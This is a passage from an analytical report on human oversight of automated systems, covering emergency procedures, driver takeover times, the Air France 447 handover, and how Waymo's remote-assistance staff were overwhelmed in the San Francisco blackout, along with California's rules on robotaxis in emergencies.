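A procedure can also fail because it relies on the equipment that has broken. At the waterworks, the sensor that controls dosing reads low. If software selects a checklist from that reading, the operator gets instructions for low chlorine, and the first step may be to increase the dose. A safer checklist begins with a step that is right whichever sensor is wrong, such as switching to the fixed dose. The next step is to test a sample by hand before changing anything else.

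Automatic ticks can mislead in the same way. A green line may show only that a switch has moved, and the valve it controls could still be stuck. The operator needs to see the result, such as a change in flow, before treating the step as done.

Amazu and colleagues built this problem into their overheating-reactor scenario. The temperature controller had failed and the manual slider for the cooling water did not work, so participants had to manage by other means until a field worker could make the repair. An operator in that position needs a line on what to do if the step has no effect.

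Participants also had trouble when procedures didn't say how long a correction would take. They often thought it wasn't working and tried something else, sometimes the wrong thing. An instruction such as "Wait four minutes, then check that the pressure is rising" would have given them a reason to leave the controls alone.

### Looking at the screen instead of the patient

Reading a prompt takes attention away from the task it describes. The paper on the guided phone app cites earlier simulations in which bedside aids made care worse by delaying chest compressions. One remedy is to have people start the few urgent steps from memory, then turn to the screen.

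Even a large shared screen takes time to read. *Evaluating a Shared Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Arrest* (Rajic, Olanka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 20 doctors and nurses looked up information on a prototype of the InterFACE wall screen. They found the right answer 81% of the time and took about eight seconds on average. The test was in a conference room without a patient, although the participants had no training with the screen and would presumably get faster. The researchers found five major design problems, mostly crowded or hard-to-find information.

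Headsets keep the text in view, but the wearer still has to read it. *Applications of Augmented Reality for Prehospital Emergency Care*, a review of randomised trials, includes two trials on sorting casualties after a disaster. Headset guidance made the sorting more accurate in one trial, but in the other, people with the guidance were slower and no more accurate.

Crowded controls add another risk. A Torino participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

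### Steps chosen or written by a language model

A language model can select a procedure that people have already checked, or it can write new steps for the situation. If it selects the wrong procedure, the operator can still compare the procedure's title with what is happening. New steps might fit an unusual emergency better, but nobody has tested them.

Some systems give a language model existing manuals or procedures to work from. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator so that it could combine live flight data and weather with passages from the manuals for that aircraft type. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) put written operating procedures into the instructions for agents that run factory machines. When the procedures did not cover an event, the agents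 usually improvised from common sense, and their commands were not always accurate.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well models manage without a handbook. Twelve models took the role of pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit, where they could read instruments and set switches. Each model attempted 73 emergency tasks on two types of light aircraft, with three runs per task. A run counted as a success only if the model met all the goals in the aircraft's handbook and never broke a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, and the weakest in 12.3%.

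The best model succeeded all three times on only 53% of the tasks. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, the figure would have been about 38%, so some tasks were consistently easier for it than others. That helps a pilot only if someone has identified the easier tasks beforehand. Newer models, or the same models with the handbook, would probably do better.

For a human crew, the kinds of mistakes matter more than the exact scores. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the essential result, such as restarting the engine, but left other required steps undone. A pilot following that advice would see a running engine and have little reason to look for a missing step. In 296 of the 2,628 total runs, a model broke a safety rule, for instance by using a setting that the handbook forbids in that situation. The simulator carried out such actions without warning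 the model.

Several models also produced the same mistaken reasons, which sounded sensible in general but contradicted that aircraft's handbook. Using a second model to check the first may therefore produce agreement without making the advice safer.

There is much less evidence on what people do when a model gives them the wrong steps in an emergency. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) simulated emergency decisions in a nuclear plant, but language models also played the operators. *NuHF Claw* (2026) tested an AI agent for reactor procedures with only three people, all graduate students. The intelligence analyst's false report about the Chinese ship suggests that people may accept a polished mistake. Some Torino participants instead gave up on their AI assistant, which used a probabilistic model rather than a language model. Others turned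 to it only when they had no time to follow the written procedure, and therefore the least time to check its advice.

Language models might be more useful for checking the data a procedure relies on. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an assistant built on GPT-4o flagged impossible sensor readings, such as negative flow rates, during a routine start-up. A slowly drifting chlorine sensor would be harder to catch, because each reading looks plausible by itself.

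For the waterworks, staff could write and rehearse procedures for the likely failures in a few days, so having a model write new ones at 2 am would add risk for little benefit. The case for a model is stronger in an emergency like Qantas 32, where no written procedure fits the combination of faults. The crew would have no approved list to compare the model's steps with, so they would need to check its reasoning themselves, at least before any step they couldn't undo.

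## Passing control from the machine to a person

The Qantas crew had nearly two hours to deal with the problems on their aircraft, but a driver who receives a takeover request may have less than ten seconds. In that time, control has to pass from the car to the driver without a gap in which neither is steering. Most drivers in experiments respond within two or three seconds, but the design's safety depends mainly on those who take longer.

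### The steps of a handover

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film, and its software detects that the lane markings end ten seconds ahead.

| Step | In the car | How anyone could tell it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A chime and a spoken "Take over" | The car's log |
| Noticing | The driver looks up | A camera that tracks the driver's eyes |
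| Regaining awareness | The driver checks the road, mirrors and speed | Glances at the mirrors, a weak sign |
| Acceptance | The driver grips the wheel and presses a button | The button press |
| Action | The driver steers or brakes | Movement of the wheel or pedal |
| Confirmation | The car stops steering and announces "You are driving" | The driver carries on steering |

The car should keep steering until the driver accepts control, so its designers have to decide what counts as acceptance. If any movement of the wheel counts, a driver can take over by accident with a knee. Accepting only a button press avoids this, but a driver who grabs the wheel may then wrongly believe they are in control. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) put the button on the simulator's steering wheel, within reach of the thumb, which seems a sensible compromise.

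Researchers usually time a takeover only up to the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines *takeover time* as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which generally means turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. A driver who swerves without seeing the lorry alongside can therefore have a short takeover time. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which drivers responded in about 10 seconds but needed another 25 to 30 to regain stable control.

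### How pilots hand over control

US flight instructors teach pilots to hand over control aloud, using three calls. The pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "You have the flight controls" so that the other knows the reply was heard. The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes, then looks across to check that the other has the controls. Airline crews often use a shorter version with two calls.

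An autopilot that has lost its data can't wait for a reply. It sounds a warning and disconnects, whether or not anyone is ready.

### Air France flight 447

The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, published its final report on Air France 447 in 2012. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Shortly after 2:00 am, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying and was also the captain's relief. The other copilot, who had just moved into the captain's seat, had more than twice as many flying hours (6,547 against 2,936).

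At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice had probably blocked the speed sensors, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot on the right said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. As the aircraft climbed, his colleague asked him several times to descend, then called repeatedly for the captain. At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing their lift, began to sound continuously.

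At 2:11:37 the copilot on the left said "controls to the left" and took priority, a setting that makes one pilot's stick override the other's. The copilot on the right took priority back almost immediately, without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later, and the aircraft was soon falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. About 40 seconds before the recording ends, both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and the one on the right said, "go ahead you have the controls". All 228 people on board died.

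In the first takeover, a pilot took the controls and announced it almost at once, which is close to perfect by the usual measure. But he did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and he was already making large movements of the stick. The second handover failed because one pilot announced that he was taking control and the other never agreed to give it up. The two sticks on this Airbus do not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

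It was also unclear who was in command. The captain's relief was the less experienced copilot, in the right-hand seat. The other copilot, in the captain's seat, gave him instructions but waited 92 seconds after the disconnection before trying to take over. A proper spoken handover would probably have stopped them working against each other. It might not have saved the aircraft, because whoever had the controls would still have needed to identify the stall, which the crew never did.

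### A time budget for nearly everyone

A person can take over only if the time they need fits within the time budget. Liang and colleagues call the budget minus the time needed the *takeover buffer*, and a negative buffer means the driver is too late. A design needs a positive buffer for nearly every driver, so we can tell little about its safety from an average takeover time.

Most response times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. A *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. As an illustration, suppose the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.5. Then

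share too late = 1 − Φ(ln(*B*/*m*) / *s*),

where *B* is the budget, *m* the median, *s* the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 5-second budget, ln(5/2.5)/0.5 is about 1.39, so about 8% of people are too late, although the typical driver uses only half the budget. The slowest 1% need over 8 seconds.

The driver also needs time to finish the manoeuvre. A car braking hard from 100 km/h travels about 55 metres before it stops, a distance it would cover in 2 seconds at its original speed. If a stationary lorry is ahead, the driver therefore has to start braking at least 2 seconds before the time budget runs out.

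| Time budget | Too late to make any input | Too late to stop before the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% | 36% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 1% |
| 12 seconds | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With a 10-second budget, 10,000 such requests would lead to about 100 collisions if nothing else stopped the car.

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the tail. An engineer who assumed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would expect about 1 driver in 3,000 to need more than 8 seconds, instead of 1 in 100. An experiment with 30 people would usually include nobody that slow, so researchers could hardly tell the two curves apart from its results.

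### Measured takeover times

The largest meta-analysis supports the typical take-over times in that example better than the extreme ones. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. A log-normal curve fitted these averages better than a bell curve, but this is only indirect evidence about individual drivers.

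The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and so had little reason to hurry. When studies compared a long budget with a short one, drivers with the long budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position. A slow average may therefore be a good sign, and drivers may respond quickly because they are in an emergency. The table above is also only a rough guide, since it assumes people respond at the same speed whatever the budget.

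Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. If it added that much to the median in the example and left the spread unchanged, 30% of drivers would miss the 5-second deadline instead of 8%. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where a takeover might be urgent.

Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. Many experiments average over several takeovers per person, whereas an owner's first real request might come after months of uneventful driving. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, whom designers most need to know about. Nearly all the studies used simulators, which may make takeover times longer because a driver in no danger has less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, since crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver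 who has fallen asleep.

Takeovers appear to be faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably trained testers who expected to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over. Training doesn't guarantee attention either, since the safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe was looking away from the road.

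Experimenters often give drivers a budget of 7 seconds to take over, but a 2013 study that helped establish this figure found that drivers had low awareness of the situation at 7 seconds. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In one that tested four budgets, average takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.5 with an 11-second one, then fell to 3.1 with a 15-second one. Most of the extra time therefore remained as a buffer. The main risk of a very early request is that the driver sees nothing wrong, takes it for a false alarm and ignores it.

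### Sound, vibration and adaptive requests

The warning can use up much of the time a person has to take over. Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, had 30 people watch a television series in a driving simulator. Each person received four takeover requests, each 7 seconds before a collision and with a different combination of screen message, voice and seat vibration.

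| Request | Average time to react | Average time to carry out the takeover | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, voice and vibration | 1.0 s | 2.1 s | 1 of 29 |
| Screen and voice | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | 2 of 28 |
| Voice and vibration | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2 of 29 |
| Screen and vibration | 2.8 s | 3.5 s | 8 of 28 |

Without the voice, takeovers took an average of 6.3 of the 7 seconds. This is good evidence for including sound when people are watching a film, but weaker evidence against vibration, because the researchers produced the vibration with a massage cushion. In the few studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare, people took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included vibration or sound than when it was purely visual.

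Wang and colleagues excluded six cases as participants' errors, including some in which the person failed to take over. Even among the 114 takeovers they kept, 21 came within a second of a collision. They also conclude that vibration makes people brake harder, but their test statistic (F = 0.661) does not match their p-value of 0.011, so that finding needs checking.

An *adaptive* request changes its timing or form to suit the driver and the road. Gomaa and colleagues tested the timing and position of the warning in two simulator studies, with 37 and 29 participants and time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. They suggest more time and a display on the windscreen for harmless events in complex surroundings, and less time and a lower display for hazards in simple surroundings. A car using these rules would have to assess both the scene and the driver's state, for example by tracking the driver's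 eyes.

An adaptive system can delay a takeover request when the driver is alert, but it can't give a distracted driver more warning than its detection range and speed allow. At 130 km/h, a 10-second warning requires detecting the problem about 360 metres away. A car whose sensors can't reach that far could slow down whenever the driver looks absorbed in something else, so that the driver would have more time to respond to any later request.

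### Explaining why the car asked

A driver who hears "Take over!" in light fog on a bend may not know whether the fog or the bend is the problem. Matsuo and colleagues tested spoken explanations with 45 people aged 22 to 28 in a simulator. The simulated car could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or visibility under 40 metres, and it normally asked the driver to take over 10 seconds before reaching either limit. One group of 15 heard only "Take over!", a second heard the cause as well ("Thick fog, take over!"), and a third heard the cause and later a reason.

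The driver heard the reason for the request separately, 5 seconds after switching the automation back on, so they could listen to it when there was nothing urgent to do. The reason was that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when it can't see more than 40 metres ahead.

After 13 practice scenes, drivers reached a sharp bend where the request to take over failed to sound. The automation switched off at its limit, and a driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

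| Group | Took over before the automation switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" only | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| With the cause | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| With the cause and the later reason | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The crash counts differed across the three groups by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.044). But with 15 people per group, the true crash rate with explanations could still be as high as about 30%. The third group also scored highest on a test about the car's limits. Naming the cause improved test scores but barely changed what people did at the bend.

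Participants had no film or phone to distract them, and a road sign gave the curvature of the bend. A Level 3 driver may legitimately be looking away from the road, and an earlier explanation won't help someone who never sees the bend. The experiment suggests that repeated explanations can teach attentive drivers to recognise a limit for themselves, which role reminders such as "remain available for takeover" are not designed to do. It does not show that explanations speed up the response to a takeover request, because the test included no such requests.

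### When nobody takes over

The car needs a safe fallback for the drivers who are slowest to take over. UN Regulation 157, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted in 2020, sets one out for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorway-type roads. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The car issues a *transition demand*, the regulation's term for a takeover request, and continues driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request to do this, unless there is a severe failure. The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate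 takes about nine seconds. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

In the earlier example, all but 0.3% of drivers would respond within those 10 seconds. The rest would end up stopped on a motorway, which is dangerous but usually better than continuing with nobody in control.

On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted broader rules that also cover vehicles without a driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety management systems audited, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026). One of the two texts, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

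Drafting papers suggest the fallback was one of the harder parts to settle. In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed that a car should be able to fall back from automated to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The driver would at first supervise a car that was still steering. This seems gentler than an abrupt return to manual driving, but offering it only in some situations could add to drivers' confusion. Two of the Gothenburg drivers wrongly expected this change after a takeover request.

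GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises draft guidance on what a car should do when a police officer gives it an instruction. One class of system, ADSF-1, could transfer control to a "fallback user". Manufacturers could also arrange for someone to intervene remotely or let the officer drive. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 experts recommended deleting an explanation of how ADSF-1 and another class, ADSF-2, would reach a "mitigated risk condition", because the experts had not fully explored the differences.

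### Should a person be the fallback at all?

Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, decided against relying on a person to take over. In tests around 2013, employees who were supposed to be ready to do so put on make-up, used their phones and in one case fell asleep. The company dropped the system and concentrated on vehicles that need no takeover. Bainbridge's argument supports the same choice, and a car that can stop safely without help doesn't need its owner to be awake.

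Mercedes-Benz instead kept a human fallback, and in 2021 it won German approval for a Level 3 system under Regulation 157. Supporters of a human fallback can argue that automation can reach the road sooner if it hands over difficult situations than if it has to handle all of them. A person can also see the road without relying on the car's cameras. If mud covers those cameras, the car may need to stop, and it then has to find a safe place without being able to see. In Matsuo's experiment, the car issued no warning, and the only remaining protection was people who understood its limits.

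Stopping can be the wrong action. A car that halts on a level crossing may be in the path of a train, and one that halts in a tunnel during a fire keeps its passengers in the smoke. Stopped robotaxis have blocked fire engines. Moving again after a stop can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Moving out of traffic is usually safer after a collision, but the software had misclassified the collision.

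Systems outside road transport may not be able to stop safely. An airliner has to keep flying, and a ship that loses power in a busy strait drifts. If the waterworks stops its chlorine pump, it sends out untreated water. A fallback for these systems has to keep something running at a setting that is safe for a while. Pilots learn to hold a known nose angle and engine power if they lose their speed readings. An autopilot that did this for one minute before handing over might have given the Air France crew time to work out what had failed, but engineers would have to show that it could do so safely without speed data.

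A holding state of this kind narrows the dispute by giving the person more time. A person is a poor fallback in a 5-second emergency, when 8% or more of people may respond too late, but a much better one if the machine can keep things safe for ten minutes. The designers then have to work out how long the holding state stays safe. A fixed chlorine dose might be safe overnight in steady weather but too low within an hour of a storm washing mud into the reservoir.

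## One operator for many machines

A holding state gives a person more time to respond, as long as that person isn't already busy with another machine. Companies that run driverless taxis use a small remote staff to help a large fleet. This works when the cars run into problems at different times. On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the same problem for a whole fleet at once.

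### What a remote assistant does

California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who only advise a vehicle or give it a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer or brake it, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo uses only remote assistants.

When a Waymo car's software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to an assistant, whose advice it can follow or reject. Assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, as Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. An assistant has to understand each scene from scratch, much like Bainbridge's operators who had no time to get a feel for the plant.

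Remote assistants can give a car wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often assistants intervene, so outsiders can't tell how close the staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.

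### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the software sends a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

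For about five hours the cars had no notable problems with the dark traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the trouble began at about 5 pm, when confirmation requests started to far exceed their usual volume. That was around sunset, which may have made junctions harder to judge, but Waymo does not give a reason for the timing. Assistants took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

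Meanwhile, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor eventually asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets.

City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

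Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. A dispatcher calling to report that a car was blocking an ambulance therefore had to wait in the same backlog as the car's request for help. An emergency line is much more useful if it has its own staff, whom the company doesn't reassign when the cars need help.

### Stalled cars and stoppages

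Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so the "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" that SFCTA describes as having stalled is almost certainly a count of stoppages, not cars. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, gives a similar number.

The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them, an average of about 1.9 per car. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, or just under 4% of stoppages. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved themselves.

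The count is a poor measure of the harm. It includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, and some of the cars that people retrieved were already parked out of the way. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour stop. The commission asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's filing gives no durations, and the company declined to say at the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

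### How a backlog grows

Suppose cars send λ requests a minute, and each of *c* assistants clears μ requests a minute. As long as λ is greater than *c*μ, the backlog after *t* minutes is

backlog = (λ − *c*μ)*t*,

and the last car in line has to wait for

wait = backlog / *c*μ.

For example, 20 assistants who each take a minute per request can clear 20 requests a minute. If 50 requests a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 10 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. If the surge then ends and only 10 requests a minute arrive, the assistants need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog, so the 10-minute surge causes 40 minutes of delays.

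Cars also wait when requests come in slightly below the rate the staff can handle, because requests don't arrive evenly. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times that average one minute, cars wait about 2 seconds on average when 20 assistants receive 15 requests a minute. The average wait rises to 17 seconds at 18 requests a minute and 45 seconds at 19. A manager who watched only the average wait would see little sign of trouble until the staff were almost at their limit.

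A waiting car doesn't reach the next dark junction, so it sends no new requests, and requests arrive more slowly as the backlog grows. If a fleet of 800 sends 50 requests a minute when every car is moving, about 220 cars are waiting after 10 minutes, instead of the 300 there would be if requests kept arriving at that rate. The backlog eventually levels off at about 480 cars because 60% of the fleet is then stationary.

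Waiting cars also block the road. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers a blocked car first, that car still can't move, and the cars stuck behind it may send requests of their own. Clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first, which Smith thinks may be difficult if a company treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

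Judging by Waymo's figures, the average load was probably manageable. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly over 11 hours. Seventy assistants could have kept up with that even if every crossing had needed a one-minute check. So the requests probably came in a short burst, took much longer than a minute each, or went to far fewer than 70 people. Unless we know which of these happened, it's hard to tell how much extra staff would have helped.

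### Four ways to shorten the wait

The table applies four remedies to the example of 50 requests a minute and 20 assistants. It leaves out the drop in requests from stopped cars.

| Remedy | Requests a minute | Cars cleared a minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 50 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
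| Triage, with 5 urgent requests a minute going first | 50 | 20 | 300, none urgent | 20 minutes, or seconds if urgent |
| One reply for every three cars | 50 | up to 60 | No lasting backlog | Seconds |
| A third as many requests | 17 | 20 | No lasting backlog | Seconds |

Doubling the staff helps in any kind of emergency, but most of the extra people would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Triage doesn't clear any more cars, and it makes most of them wait longer. Still, of all the remedies, it could have helped the patient whose ambulance was 40 minutes late the most, if someone could tell which car was blocking the ambulance. Waymo told the hearing it had since set up a triage-type system.

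The company has to recognise that many cars have the same problem before it can send them all a group instruction, such as "treat every light in this district as a four-way stop". A mistake in that instruction would also reach all of those cars.

Waymo has concentrated on reducing the number of requests its cars send to assistants. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information and reduces their need for confirmation. However, a car may occasionally cross a junction where an assistant would have told it to wait. The setting is also specific to power cuts, so it would not reduce the many requests that cars might send about cracked roads and fallen wires after an earthquake.

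Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. On 20 December, it suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. An alert at 5 pm could have led Waymo to suspend service sooner, if the person who received it had the authority to do so without asking.

### Staffing ratios

California legislators considered requiring a fixed ratio of staff to cars. *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's June analysis of the bill, describes a version that required one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger cars. At that ratio, 3,000 cars on the road would require 600 people, compared with Waymo's 70.

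The committee cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that supervisors performed best with five vehicles and could cope with brief surges of up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and step in unnecessarily. This suggests that fewer cars per person is not always safer. However, Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously, so their findings may not apply to Waymo's assistants, who only answer requests.

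Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an even stricter version, with one person for every three cars, because it did not account for how often cars need help. The queue model supports this objection. If each car needs a one-minute reply once an hour, 60 cars fill an assistant's time. If a blackout makes each car send a request every five minutes, five cars are enough. The same fleet can therefore need twelve times as many assistants during a blackout as in normal conditions, so no single ratio suits both.

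By July the bill no longer contained a ratio. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the final law requires manufacturers to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That should keep connections from failing in a surge, but someone still has to be available to respond to each car.

### Who moves a stalled car

Sometimes a reply isn't enough and someone has to move the car. Waymo's remote assistants can't drive it. The company's retrieval crew can, but may be on the other side of a gridlocked city. The person standing next to the car is often a police officer or firefighter with a more urgent job. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, the company has the responsibility for moving the car, while whoever happens to be there has the ability.

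The law did little to close this gap. Conklin (2026) points out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies did not have to send anyone to help at the scene, which could leave the problem to local emergency staff. In December, a fire crew had needed a car moved out of its way. At the hearing in March, San Francisco officials said that removing the cars was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo agreed that it had relied too much on first responders. Smith regards the responders' work as in effect a subsidy to the companies.

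Waymo has a specialist Event Response Team for such cases. It works with police and firefighters and handles collisions and towing. The whole team is in the United States, as are about half of the 70 assistants on duty. So at most about 35 people, and possibly far fewer, are available for the calls that matter most to an ambulance crew.

A mass shooting in Austin, Texas, early one Sunday in March 2026 tested this arrangement with a single car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what happened from a bystander's video. A robotaxi picking up a passenger near the scene stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo's specialists. He got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later. He then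 took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a nearby garage.

The episode took less than three minutes, according to Waymo. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences. By the standards of San Francisco, the response was quick, because the officer knew the procedure and the specialists answered. But the episode still took a police officer away from a mass shooting for a couple of minutes, and it would have gone much worse if 29 callers had been ahead of him.

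An incident can also go worse when only one car is involved. In August 2025, a robotaxi became stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City, California. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Cortese's office.

### Rules for robotaxis in emergencies

California began writing rules before the blackout. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) summarises a law that requires a staffed emergency phone line and a two-way voice link in each car, through which responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. These requirements took effect on 1 July 2026. The state's motor vehicle department issued detailed rules in April that require the person who answers the phone to have situational awareness of the car, so a receptionist who only takes messages would not be enough.

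Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The San Francisco dispatchers had no such group instruction. One message replaces dozens of phone calls, although a car stuck in traffic can't leave.

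The department's only formal penalty used to be suspending or revoking a company's permit, which it seldom did. It can now also limit a fleet's size, hours or operating area. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the Assembly Committee on Transportation points out that the notice carries no specified penalty. The new reports on cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away may be more useful. Companies must now provide information that was missing after the blackout: how many minutes each car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time.

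The newer law, SB 1246, passed in September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. It requires companies to send a *local incident technician*, who goes to the car on the company's behalf, as soon as a responder asks for one. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) describes the bill as amended in mid-June. In that version, the technician has authority to relocate the car. That finally assigns the job to someone who, after arriving, has both the permission and the means to do it.

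It is less clear how soon the technicians must arrive. The transportation committee thought a fixed time limit unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable, and the final law requires the motor vehicle department to publish guidelines on reasonable response times. In a surge, cars would also have to queue for technicians. If each retrieval took half an hour, 20 technicians could clear only 40 cars an hour.

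Companies must also notify local authorities immediately of a fleetwide failure that may obstruct traffic or emergency crews. The communications committee worried that an early definition of such a failure was so broad that notices about a few cars could overload emergency officials.

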